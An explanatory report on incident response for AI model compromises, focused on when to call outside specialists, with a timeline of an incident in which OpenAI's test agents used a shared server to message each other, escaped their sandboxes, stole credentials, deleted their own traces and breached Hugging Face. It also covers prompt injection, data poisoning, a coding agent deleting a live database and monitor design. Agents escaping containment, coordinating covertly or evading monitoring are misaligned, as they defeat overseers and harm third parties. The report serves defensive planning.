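# Calling in outside AI security specialists during an incident

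## What a model compromise is and who the outside specialists are

A model compromise is an event in which an operator loses control of an AI model's weights, training data, instructions, tools or behaviour. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it. In the first hours after discovering a compromise, a company has to decide whether to call an outside specialist. An outside specialist is any person or firm, not employed by the company, that is given access to investigate or contain the incident.

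*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a regulated financial advice firm runs an assistant built on another company's model. For several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. The firm's staff can switch the assistant off and read its logs, its instructions and the documents it drew on. But they cannot inspect the model itself, so they cannot tell whether someone poisoned its training, planted a document, or slipped it instructions in a message. The supplier may also have changed the model, or the check on transactions may have been weak. The firm needs to call different specialists depending on the cause.

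### The kinds of compromise

Five kinds cover most of what companies have to deal with.

- Stolen weights: an intruder or an employee copies the model and can run it without the owner's safeguards. A neighbouring case, which Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite, is the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including hardware designs and training software, for China's benefit.
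- Poisoned training data: someone plants examples in the data so that the model learns a behaviour its operator never wanted. In the invented case above, the culprit turns out to be a poisoned fine-tuning set, the data that adapts a finished model to a particular job.
- Manipulation through inputs: a web page, email or document carries hidden instructions and the model follows them, which security researchers call prompt injection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites a paper on EchoLeak, billed there as the first real "zero-click" case in a production system, one in which the victim need not click on anything.
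- A compromised supplier: the attacker gets in through software or a service that the company relies on. After attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used code library, in May 2026, the malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took some credentials, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*.
- Unauthorised action by the model itself: in July 2025 a coding agent (a model that runs commands as well as writing text) from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Nobody had attacked it.

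US officials draw a coarser line in slides for a May 2026 workshop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI, such as model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, from "AI-induced incidents", in which misuse or malfunction causes the harm. The distinction matters when choosing a specialist, because a firm that specialises in finding intruders may be called to an incident that involves none. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of agents causing harm and found no attacker behind 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world damage. In those cases the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. That proportion should not be applied to model compromise as a whole, because the study covers only reported incidents in which agents acted through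 tools, which excludes stolen weights by definition.

### The stages of a response, and where outsiders enter

The usual reference for incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the US standards agency. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates law or security policy. Its examples all involve an attacker, but the second half of the definition does not require one, so an agent that deletes data against its owner's rules seems to qualify.

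The 2012 revision treated incident response as a loop that a separate team usually completed within a day or two. The 2025 revision assumes that recovery often takes weeks or months, and spreads the work over six functions called Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In plain terms, a company prepares, detects, contains, investigates and recovers, and it learns throughout.

A company can involve outside specialists as early as the preparation stage. Nelson and colleagues describe incident handlers who are on staff, on contract, or available when needed from a parent company, a security provider, a business partner or the police. The contract is usually a retainer, which the company signs before any incident to set the price, terms and response time. Their guidance recommends that the contract state who may act on the company's behalf. It also warns that a provider with privileged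 access is a risk, since the provider may employ a malicious insider or be broken into.

Outsiders may detect an incident before the affected company does. A provider that monitors many customers can spot a pattern that no single customer would see. People with no ties to the company also sometimes report that its systems are attacking theirs, so NIST recommends having a channel for such reports.

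The formal point for calling the company's incident response provider comes after the company declares an incident. The guidance says to make the call "if appropriate", but gives no criteria for deciding when it is. It also suggests naming one employee, usually called the incident commander, to direct the response to each incident and assign tasks. Microsoft adds in its advice on AI incidents that this person need not be the one with the deepest technical expertise.

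Who can contain the compromise depends on who controls each part of the system. The user of a hosted model can disable an application or cut a connection, but only the supplier can isolate the servers that run the model, freeze its fine-tuning or roll it back to an earlier version. Gekker and colleagues list all three as possible steps, so a company that only uses a model may need to call its supplier first. Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Nelson and colleagues note, however, that leaving an attacker active in a controlled space yields evidence, though it delays containment and can be dangerous. They want the legal department consulted beforehand.

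Most hired specialists do their work during the investigation. They establish the sequence of events and the underlying cause, and they keep records whose integrity will stand up later. During recovery, the company restores clean systems and confirms that they work. This is harder to confirm with a model, because one clean test proves little. Microsoft recommends sustained monitoring after each fix. Outsiders can also return at the learning stage to audit the response.

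### Why ordinary forensics is not enough

A conventional forensic examiner copies a disk, proves that the copy is faithful and can go back to it for years. Some evidence from an AI system can be preserved the same way, but some is lost when the system handles its next request.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence by how fast they decay. The fastest to decay is the working memory of the chips that run the model, which investigators can rarely recover. Next is the context window, the full text in front of the model when it acted, including any documents the system had fetched. It is usually lost unless the operator logged it. Messages to and from the model's tools are also lost if nobody was capturing traffic. The logs, the retrieval store (the collection of documents the system searches, which staff go on editing) and the saved records of tool calls last longer. The most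 durable layers are the checkpoints, which are stored copies of the weights, and the training data. These are often the best evidence of the cause, but usually the developer holds them and the company that was harmed can't access them.

The most useful single item for investigating an agent is the transcript, the record of one model run with its inputs, actions and outputs. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed the open-source assistant OpenClaw on a virtual machine, took an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images to see what had changed. The session transcripts were the richest evidence because they held the conversation, the tool calls and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. OpenClaw keeps its files on its owner's machine, but a company that rents a hosted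 agent may hold much less. Microsoft also notes that many AI systems log little and delete records early to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

Incidents are also hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. Models choose their words partly at random, and the result also depends on the model version, the settings, the documents retrieved and the state of the tools. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each in two otherwise identical versions, with and without the hazard blamed for the harm. They ran agents built on five current models through both. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it. In the rebuilt Replit case, agents wiped the live data in about half the sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

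An investigator who reruns a failure once and sees nothing wrong has learned very little. By the paper's calculation, even 15 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%, and 30 clean runs with about 11%. The paired design is valuable because it lets investigators test a suspected cause instead of only watching for the failure to recur. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people running a replication cannot see the company's logs. A replication can show that a hazard is enough to produce the harm in current models, but it cannot show what happened on the day.

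A hosted model adds an obstacle that rerunning the task cannot remove, because the user only exchanges text with the supplier's servers and never has the weights. The supplier may also update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, calls running the task again in that case "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that investigators lack model version attestation, a verifiable and time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it.

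In the paper's hypothetical case involving a financial firm, the supplier has the weights and training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm correlates its logs and finds with medium confidence that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The regulator has only outputs, learns that the model has since changed, and can say with low confidence that something was systematically wrong. The paper does not test its workflow on a body of real investigations, but this ranking follows from the evidence each party has and is hard to dispute.

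Companies have to put much of the remedy in place before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Defending AI Systems* that they record prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to an agent's memory. At NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that forensics on agents fails unless someone has already recorded the conditions needed to reproduce a run.

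### What the field still lacks

Gekker and colleagues drew on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The researchers describe current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Existing procedures work well enough for data leaks but largely don't fit model theft, tampering with a model, manipulation through inputs or misaligned behaviour. For these, the researchers found no clear way to detect the event, attribute it or repair the damage.

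Several of the missing pieces are directly relevant to outside help. Playbooks should differ for suppliers, users and regulators, and specify who hands over to whom. Someone needs settled authority to take disruptive steps such as shutting off access. The paper also recommends exercises that simulate a model theft, and tools that can detect tampering with a model or investigate its training data. According to its chapter on sharing incident information, few people combine machine learning with cybersecurity, and they are unevenly spread. This suggests that a company may struggle to hire the right specialist at any price.

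Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper says that several of its recommendations could expand the firm's market. The recommendations it names concern testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, not incident response. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes a similar gap, listing the reproduction and forensic analysis of agent incidents as open research problems. Work has started. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for poisoned training data and prompt injection, and Raunak and Cihon announced two NIST workstreams, one for attacks on AI and one for misuse and malfunction.

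### Who the outside specialists are

An incident response firm traces, contains and documents break-ins, and its expertise is in networks, accounts and stolen credentials. A machine-learning security specialist examines the model itself, comparing its weights with a known good copy or searching the training data for planted examples. An independent evaluator is an outside research group, such as METR, that studies what a model did and why. One incident can call for more than one of these specialists. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's models acted inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

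Outside lawyers advise on duties and liability. Their involvement can also bring parts of the investigation under legal privilege, the rules that let a company refuse to give opponents communications and documents made for legal advice or litigation. Lawyers also negotiate two terms that limit what the other outside specialists can find and publish. The scope is the dates, systems and questions that a specialist may examine. A redaction right is the company's contractual power to remove non-public information from the specialist's report.

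Government bodies range from police and regulators to technical response teams. The US AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quote, calls for AI to be covered in those teams' standards and in their "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a site.

| Outsider | Question it can answer | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response firm | How did someone get in, what did they reach, and are they still there? | Network and account logs, disk images, cloud records, tool-call logs |
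| Machine-learning security specialist | Did someone alter the model or its training data? | Weights, checkpoints, training data and pipeline; for a hosted model, the supplier's cooperation |
| Independent evaluator | What did the model do, why, and would it do so again? | Transcripts with chain of thought, the same model version, staff who can explain the setup |
| Outside lawyer | What must the company report, and what may it withhold? | The facts as they emerge, contracts, draft findings |
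| The model's supplier | Did the model change, and does the cause lie inside it? | Its own weights and records, plus the user's prompts, timestamps and logs |
| Government body | Is this a crime, a breach of regulation or part of a wider campaign? | Reports and preserved evidence; more by agreement or legal order |

The supplier holds the best evidence but may also be at fault. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, finds that existing frameworks give operators little guidance on models a vendor controls. Its worked example of an electricity grid includes confusion over whether the vendor or the operator is responsible. A user who doubts the supplier's account can ask for the underlying records, but suppliers don't yet have a standard procedure for disclosing them.

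## When to call for outside help

A company should call an outside specialist when its own staff cannot work out in time what happened, or when others would have good reason to doubt their answer. NIST's guidance leaves the timing to judgement, so each company has to write its own criteria, preferably before an incident. A criterion is only useful if responders can tell whether it has been met before they know how serious the incident is.

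### Seven criteria and their signs

The clearest reason to call outside specialists is that the response depends on a question nobody on staff can answer, such as whether someone has altered the model's weights. The company should ask its other departments first, because someone there may know the answer. OpenAI writes in its technical report that misbehaviour by agents may not fit its usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board.

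A company that has the necessary skills may also need outside help if its staff don't have enough time. The sign is a backlog of unread evidence that grows from one shift to the next. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At two minutes an event, reading them all would take one person about 14 working weeks. Hugging Face used its own open-source models for the reconstruction, as OpenAI (2026) noted, so software can now do some of the work that a company once had to hire people for, although people still have to check the result.

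Unknown extent is harder to judge as a reason to call, because every investigation starts without knowing how far the intrusion spread. It becomes a reason when the list of affected systems keeps growing after the first day or so, or when nobody can find where the intrusion began. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face. A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found further traces, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites.

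A company should call for outside help when evidence is about to disappear and it can't make sound copies itself. The evidence may be at risk because logs are due to expire, a supplier has announced that it will retire the model, or the company has decided to rebuild a server. Responders may also destroy evidence themselves, since wiping an infected machine removes the traces on it, so the company should call before it cleans anything.

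A company whose model has harmed another organisation may do well to call in outside specialists, even if its own staff have all the skills needed. Signs of such harm include the other organisation's name, credentials or data in the logs, or a message from its staff. The other organisation holds part of the evidence and has good reason to distrust the company's account of the attack. A third party that both sides accept can establish facts that neither could establish alone.

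A conflict of interest exists when the people running the inquiry made one of the decisions it should examine, or when the answer affects something the company wants, such as a product launch. In July, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models in the incident had met the "critical" standard in its own risk policy. An expert told the magazine that, on a plain reading, they had. OpenAI did not answer and pointed to a review with external advisers, overseen by its board-level Safety and Security Committee. More skill or staff would not have removed the conflict.

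A company that investigates its own incident also decides what to publish. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nobody had hired the researchers, who worked from the wiki's edit history.

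The sign of a legal or insurance need is a document, such as a subpoena, a letter asking the company to preserve records, a customer contract that promises an independent investigation, or an insurance policy that requires prompt notice or a firm from the insurer's list. The company can read its contracts and policies before an incident, but subpoenas and preservation letters come late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, about five weeks after the company had linked its models to the breach, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. If a company waits for such a letter before calling specialists, any evidence that has expired by then will be lost.

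The criteria differ in urgency. Disappearing evidence or continuing harm to others justifies a call the same day, because nobody can make up the lost time. A lack of skill or staff time justifies a call after a quick search for help inside the company. If the reason is a conflict of interest, the call can wait for days or even weeks, as long as someone preserves the records and the eventual reviewer can see them all.

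### What guidance and company frameworks offer instead

AI companies' own documents use phrases similar to NIST's "if appropriate". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to triage, investigate, escalate and remedy potential safety incidents "as appropriate". OpenAI wrote the framework partly to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, staff assess the severity of an incident and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and take action "if necessary". OpenAI may also hold a retrospective "if needed".

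The incident section of OpenAI's framework doesn't mention outside responders. It tells staff to consider whether the law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". That could cover a call to a specialist, but the section gives no criteria for deciding when to make one. OpenAI does set a measurable threshold elsewhere in the document, where it defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

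Loose wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development.

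Scores for external audit and review ranged widely. The Emirati company G42 received 90% for promising annual audits and outside advice. Anthropic received 75% for roughly annual reviews that check only whether it followed its procedures. OpenAI received 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each received 10%. Even the best promises concern scheduled audits and tests, so a company could keep them all without ever calling in outside help during an incident.

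The vague wording gives responders discretion, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. They also warn that published commitments may not match what companies do in practice. OpenAI, for example, brought in outsiders in July, though the incident section of its framework doesn't mention them. A list of signs would leave most of the responders' discretion intact. They could still decide against calling, but they would have to record which signs they had seen and why they thought them insufficient, so that a later reviewer could check their reasoning.

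### The criteria applied to OpenAI's timeline

The July incident grew out of OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server called Artifactory that supplied software packages. From May onwards, agents used that server to leave one another messages and found ways to reach the internet through it.

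On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the Artifactory server the evening before, but responders did not find evidence of that until 5 July.

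From what the staff could see on 27 June, the criterion of unknown extent clearly applied. Agents that should have been working separately were communicating and moving through the network, and nobody had established how far they had got. The criterion of missing skill probably applied too, since the responders could describe the behaviour but seem not to have recognised its importance. Even so, the obvious first step was to stop the run, which did not require outside help.

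The case for calling outside help was much stronger on 5 July. Agent activity had knocked Artifactory offline late the previous day, and responders found an unauthorised user account, altered settings and add-on programs that could run commands, which together indicated an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

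Several criteria for calling in outside help applied on 5 July. The agents had held administrator access for nine days, so the extent of the incident was unknown. The response lacked skill, because its leaders did not know about the message board. The rebuild put evidence at risk by clearing the board from the running server, although OpenAI had reduced much of that risk by keeping the old storage. A conflict of interest was also starting to form, because OpenAI's own staff had let a run continue eight days earlier and any honest investigator would have to ask why.

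A call that evening would have given an outside firm a little over five days before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, on 11 July. Over the next two days the agents ran code on 41 of those servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

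The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents took over a machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI's technical timeline also lists the deletion of programs and storage that the agents had created, 26 minutes before the shutdown began. The extent of the intrusion was unknown and evidence was disappearing, which are both reasons to call for outside help. When an intruder may have access to a company's monitoring, the company also has a reason to want a check from someone who does not depend on that monitoring.

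On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. It was now clear that another organisation had been harmed, which also created the conflict of interest and the legal need. The extent was still unknown. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, but it then found another copy from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

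| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff could see | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Network scan; agents sharing messages and moving between systems | Unknown extent; probably missing skill |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise; server due for a rebuild | Unknown extent; missing skill; evidence at risk; early signs of a conflict of interest |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity, then a wider internal compromise | Unknown extent; evidence at risk |
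| 20 July | Credentials and records that matched Hugging Face's investigation | Harm to others; conflict of interest; legal need; unknown extent |

OpenAI has not published the date it hired outside advisers. In its 29 July update, it said it had worked with external advisers, including CrowdStrike, "since the early days of the incident response". A spokesperson had mentioned such advisers to Fortune by 25 July. If "the incident response" means the one that began on 19 July, the advisers started within six days of that day's alert, which is reasonably quick, and 14 to 20 days after the 5 July compromise.

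### What OpenAI concedes and what hindsight leaves open

OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying post on 26 August. In the report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote "should have" instead, and added that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Both passages concern the response in general, and OpenAI does not write in either that it should have called in outsiders sooner.

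Nobody has published the facts needed to conclude that a call for outside help on 27 June or 5 July would have prevented the breach. The most important missing fact is how many similar alerts came to nothing. If network scans by agents under test set off an alarm every week, the decision to let one run continue looks ordinary, but it looks careless if this was the first such alarm.

It is also unclear whether an outside firm would have prevented the breach. After the rebuild, the agents got out by exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw, which an outside team might have missed too. A cautious team could still have prevented the breach without finding the flaw, by advising OpenAI to keep its tests off until someone understood the message board. But the company already employed people who had seen the board in May. A working channel between them and the security staff might have achieved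 the same result at almost no cost.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring, which reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face if the current version had been running. That is plausible, but OpenAI also says it used the hindsight of its investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A test on the case that shaped the monitor is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

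### A threshold for making the call

A simple calculation shows how worried responders should be before they pick up the telephone. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is serious, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of that loss that outside help would avert, and *C* the full cost of calling. The company pays *C* whether or not the incident turns out to be serious. In return it can expect to avert *p* × *r* × *L*. Calling is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the cost, so the company should call when

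*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that calling costs $80,000, a serious incident would cost $4 million, and outside help would avert a fifth of that loss. The help is then worth $800,000 in a serious incident, so the threshold for calling is a 10% chance that the incident is serious ($80,000 / $800,000). A company that decides against calling should therefore be more than 90% sure that the alert is minor.

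The fee is only part of *C*. Every additional person who sees the evidence could leak it, and a leak might cost the company customers or expose an unfixed flaw. A 5% chance of a leak that would cost $2 million adds $100,000 to the expected cost of calling and raises the threshold to 22.5%. A 20% chance of the same leak raises it to 60%. Above a 36% chance of a leak, calling costs more than it could save, and the company should not call however serious the incident looks.

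| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 5% chance of a $2 million leak | 22.5% |
| 20% chance of a $2 million leak | 60% |
| Outside help averts a tenth of the loss instead of a fifth | 20% |
| A serious incident costs $40 million | 1% |
| A $5,000 first consultation that averts a twentieth of the loss | 2.5% |

These calculations probably overstate the effect of leaks, because news of a false alarm is much less damaging than news of a real break-in. If a leak costs $2 million only when the incident is serious, a 5% chance of a leak reduces the value of help from $800,000 to $700,000 and raises the threshold to only 11.4%. A 20% chance of a leak raises it to 20%. This matters because fear of publicity is a natural reason to delay, and it is easy to exaggerate.

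Based on the last row of the table, a company can act early by briefly consulting a firm on retainer. This costs little and discloses little, so it makes sense at a much lower level of suspicion than a full investigation does. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting a few hours to learn more, which is sensible when the answer will come soon and nothing is getting worse. Waiting is a poor choice when evidence is expiring, because *r* falls with every hour of delay.

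None of the inputs is easy to estimate. To estimate *p*, a company needs a record of past alerts and how they ended, and few organisations can have many examples of compromised models. *L* depends mostly on rare, very large losses. OpenAI writes that its response brought significant cost and delays to its research, but gives no dollar figure. *L* also depends on whose losses count. A company that ignores the damage to Hugging Face and other third parties will set its threshold too high from society's point of view.

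The value of *r* is the least certain. No controlled comparison of early and late outside help in AI incidents seems to exist, and OpenAI's two accounts don't estimate what its advisers prevented. Simply comparing companies that called with those that did not would mislead, because companies tend to call when an incident is bad, so their losses would be higher on average even if the help worked well. A fairer comparison would match incidents by severity at discovery and measure how the delay before calling affected the outcome. Companies would have to publish the date of the call, which OpenAI has not done.

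So the formula can expose the assumptions behind a decision, but it cannot determine what a company's threshold should be. A responder who refuses to call for outside help when there is a 30% chance of a serious incident must believe that the loss would be small, that help would achieve little or that a leak is likely. Colleagues can then challenge that belief.

### The case against calling early

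Outside specialists slow a response down before they speed it up, because someone has to explain the systems to them, grant them access and answer their questions. In the first hours, that person is usually one of the few who could be containing the damage. On 20 July OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts within hours. That work depended on knowing OpenAI's systems, so an outside firm could hardly have done it faster, and briefing one then might have delayed it.

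Confidentiality is the other serious objection to bringing in an outside firm. An early investigation may turn up flaws that have no fix yet, as OpenAI's did with Artifactory. Each outsider who learns of such a flaw adds to the risk that an attacker will too. A company can reduce this risk by giving the firm a narrow question and only the relevant records, but the firm may then miss the cause.

These objections justify containing the incident first and keeping the first request small, but not waiting for weeks. OpenAI's run of 27 June was still going days later, and by 5 July the emergency work was finished within hours. Between 6 July and the breach, the company had time to brief an outside firm without taking anyone away from an emergency.

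The volume of incidents is a harder problem. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of them, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The incidents included attempts to escape sandboxes, bypass safeguards and evade monitoring. Some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, some of the attempts failed, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the company. The total is therefore not a count of compromises in the sense used here, but somebody has to sort through the incidents to find the compromises.

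Such numbers result from the scale of testing. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which it had designed so that the model could solve the task only by escaping. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, as Mills' sources pointed out, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces thousands of cases. Calling a firm for each of 20,000 incidents at $80,000 per call would cost $1.6 billion. If one incident in a thousand were serious, outside help would be worth at most $800 per incident under the formula.

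It therefore makes sense to consider related incidents together when deciding whether to call. Ten runs in which the same model misuses the same server are one problem, and together they give a much higher *p* than any one of them alone. The agents' messages on Artifactory in May, the network scan in June and the outage in July might each have looked minor to the people who saw them, but anyone who had considered all three together would have had a good case for a call.

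A company can also hire outsiders to study a model's overall behaviour without waiting for an incident. Mills reports that Anthropic has commissioned a third-party safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Outside reviewers can look for patterns across cases that staff had dismissed individually. This kind of review does not replace an emergency call, because logs may expire before the reviewers arrive.

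### OpenAI's severity triggers and the 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI began expanding its plan for AI safety incidents to include a protocol for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The protocol will link types of behaviour to levels of severity and set a response for each level. The behaviours include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation, and circumventing another company's security controls. OpenAI was still developing these triggers when it described them on 26 August.

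A second change was a time limit. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, the first shutdown came more than five hours after the alert.

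The time limit alone might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders had traced the alert to agents in a test that were scanning the network, and they judged that this was acceptable. Someone applying the new rule could make the same mistake by treating an alert with a known cause as a false positive. The severity triggers handle this better, because unauthorised coordination between agents would call for escalation even when staff understood how it was happening.

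A pause also requires a stop mechanism that works. A research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

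OpenAI has separate rules for telling the public about incidents. Under a procedure announced in September, any employee may flag a suspected case of misbehaviour, and staff who are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer. An outside investigator would often be most useful in these cases, because another organisation has been harmed and holds some of the evidence.

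As OpenAI described them in August, the severity triggers and the 30-minute rule govern escalation inside the company, and neither involves calling in outsiders. If staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes, that would be a natural time to call a firm on retainer, but under the rule they only pause the activity.

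## Who may authorise the call

A responder who is convinced the company needs outside help may still lack the authority to bring it in. Putting a specialist to work requires permission to declare an incident, spend money, sign a contract, grant access to systems and release confidential information. Few companies give one person all five permissions, and if any is missing, the specialist may have to wait while the damage continues.

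Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll, in *Responding to AI Incidents*, slides for the law firm Mayer Brown, list uncertainty over roles among the difficulties companies should expect. They point out that the label a company gives an event affects who responds and which plan they follow. People who disagree about whether a misbehaving agent is a security incident, a safety incident or a software fault may therefore end up disagreeing about who is in charge.

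### The five permissions

Job titles vary, but the powers usually fall roughly as follows.

| Permission | Usual holder | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander or security chief | The response plan doesn't start, and systems go on deleting old logs |
| Spend money | Security chief up to a limit, then the chief executive | The firm answers the telephone but doesn't begin work |
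| Sign a contract | General counsel (the company's chief lawyer) or another officer | No confidentiality terms bind the firm, and a careful firm refuses to start |
| Grant access to systems | Security chief, with the team that runs the system | The specialist has a contract and nothing to examine |
| Release confidential information | General counsel; the chief executive or a board committee for the most sensitive material | The specialist can't compare findings with a supplier or a victim |

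People more junior than the table suggests must be able to declare an incident. Many companies appoint an incident commander only after someone has declared one, so the employee on call at night needs this power too. That employee should also be able to stop an activity. OpenAI says that when agents scanned its network on 27 June, the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue. It has since promised to clarify who makes such decisions.

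The authority to approve spending and the authority to sign a contract may belong to different people, though companies often treat them as one power. A security chief with a large budget can approve an invoice but may not be able to commit the company to a confidentiality clause or a cap on the outside firm's liability. The general counsel can agree to those terms but may have no budget for forensics. Lawyers may also prefer to hire the firm themselves to protect legal privilege.

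Access and release are also easy to confuse. Access lets a specialist read a log on the company's own systems, while release lets the specialist take a copy away or discuss it with another company. OpenAI and Hugging Face must have released some confidential information to each other to match their findings on 20 July.

Granting access is harder when the intruder has reached the system that controls it. On 19 July the agents obtained authentication tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity service, which controls who can use which systems. If a company creates an outside specialist's account through a compromised service, the intruder may be able to see or use it, so it makes sense to keep a few emergency accounts on a separate system.

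A board committee rarely needs to approve a first call. It is better suited to deciding exceptional requests, such as letting an outside firm hold a copy of the model's weights, and to overseeing the managers who run the response.

### Authority delegated in advance

A company can settle most of this beforehand in a short document signed by the chief executive. The document gives named posts the power to act up to stated limits, lists their deputies, and sets how long a call can go unanswered before the power passes to the next person.

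The spending limits have to match real prices. In the invented figures used earlier, a first consultation costs $5,000 and a full call $80,000. An incident commander with a limit of $10,000 could then consult a firm alone at any hour, and a security chief with a limit of $100,000 could start the investigation. A limit of $50,000 would leave the security chief $30,000 short.

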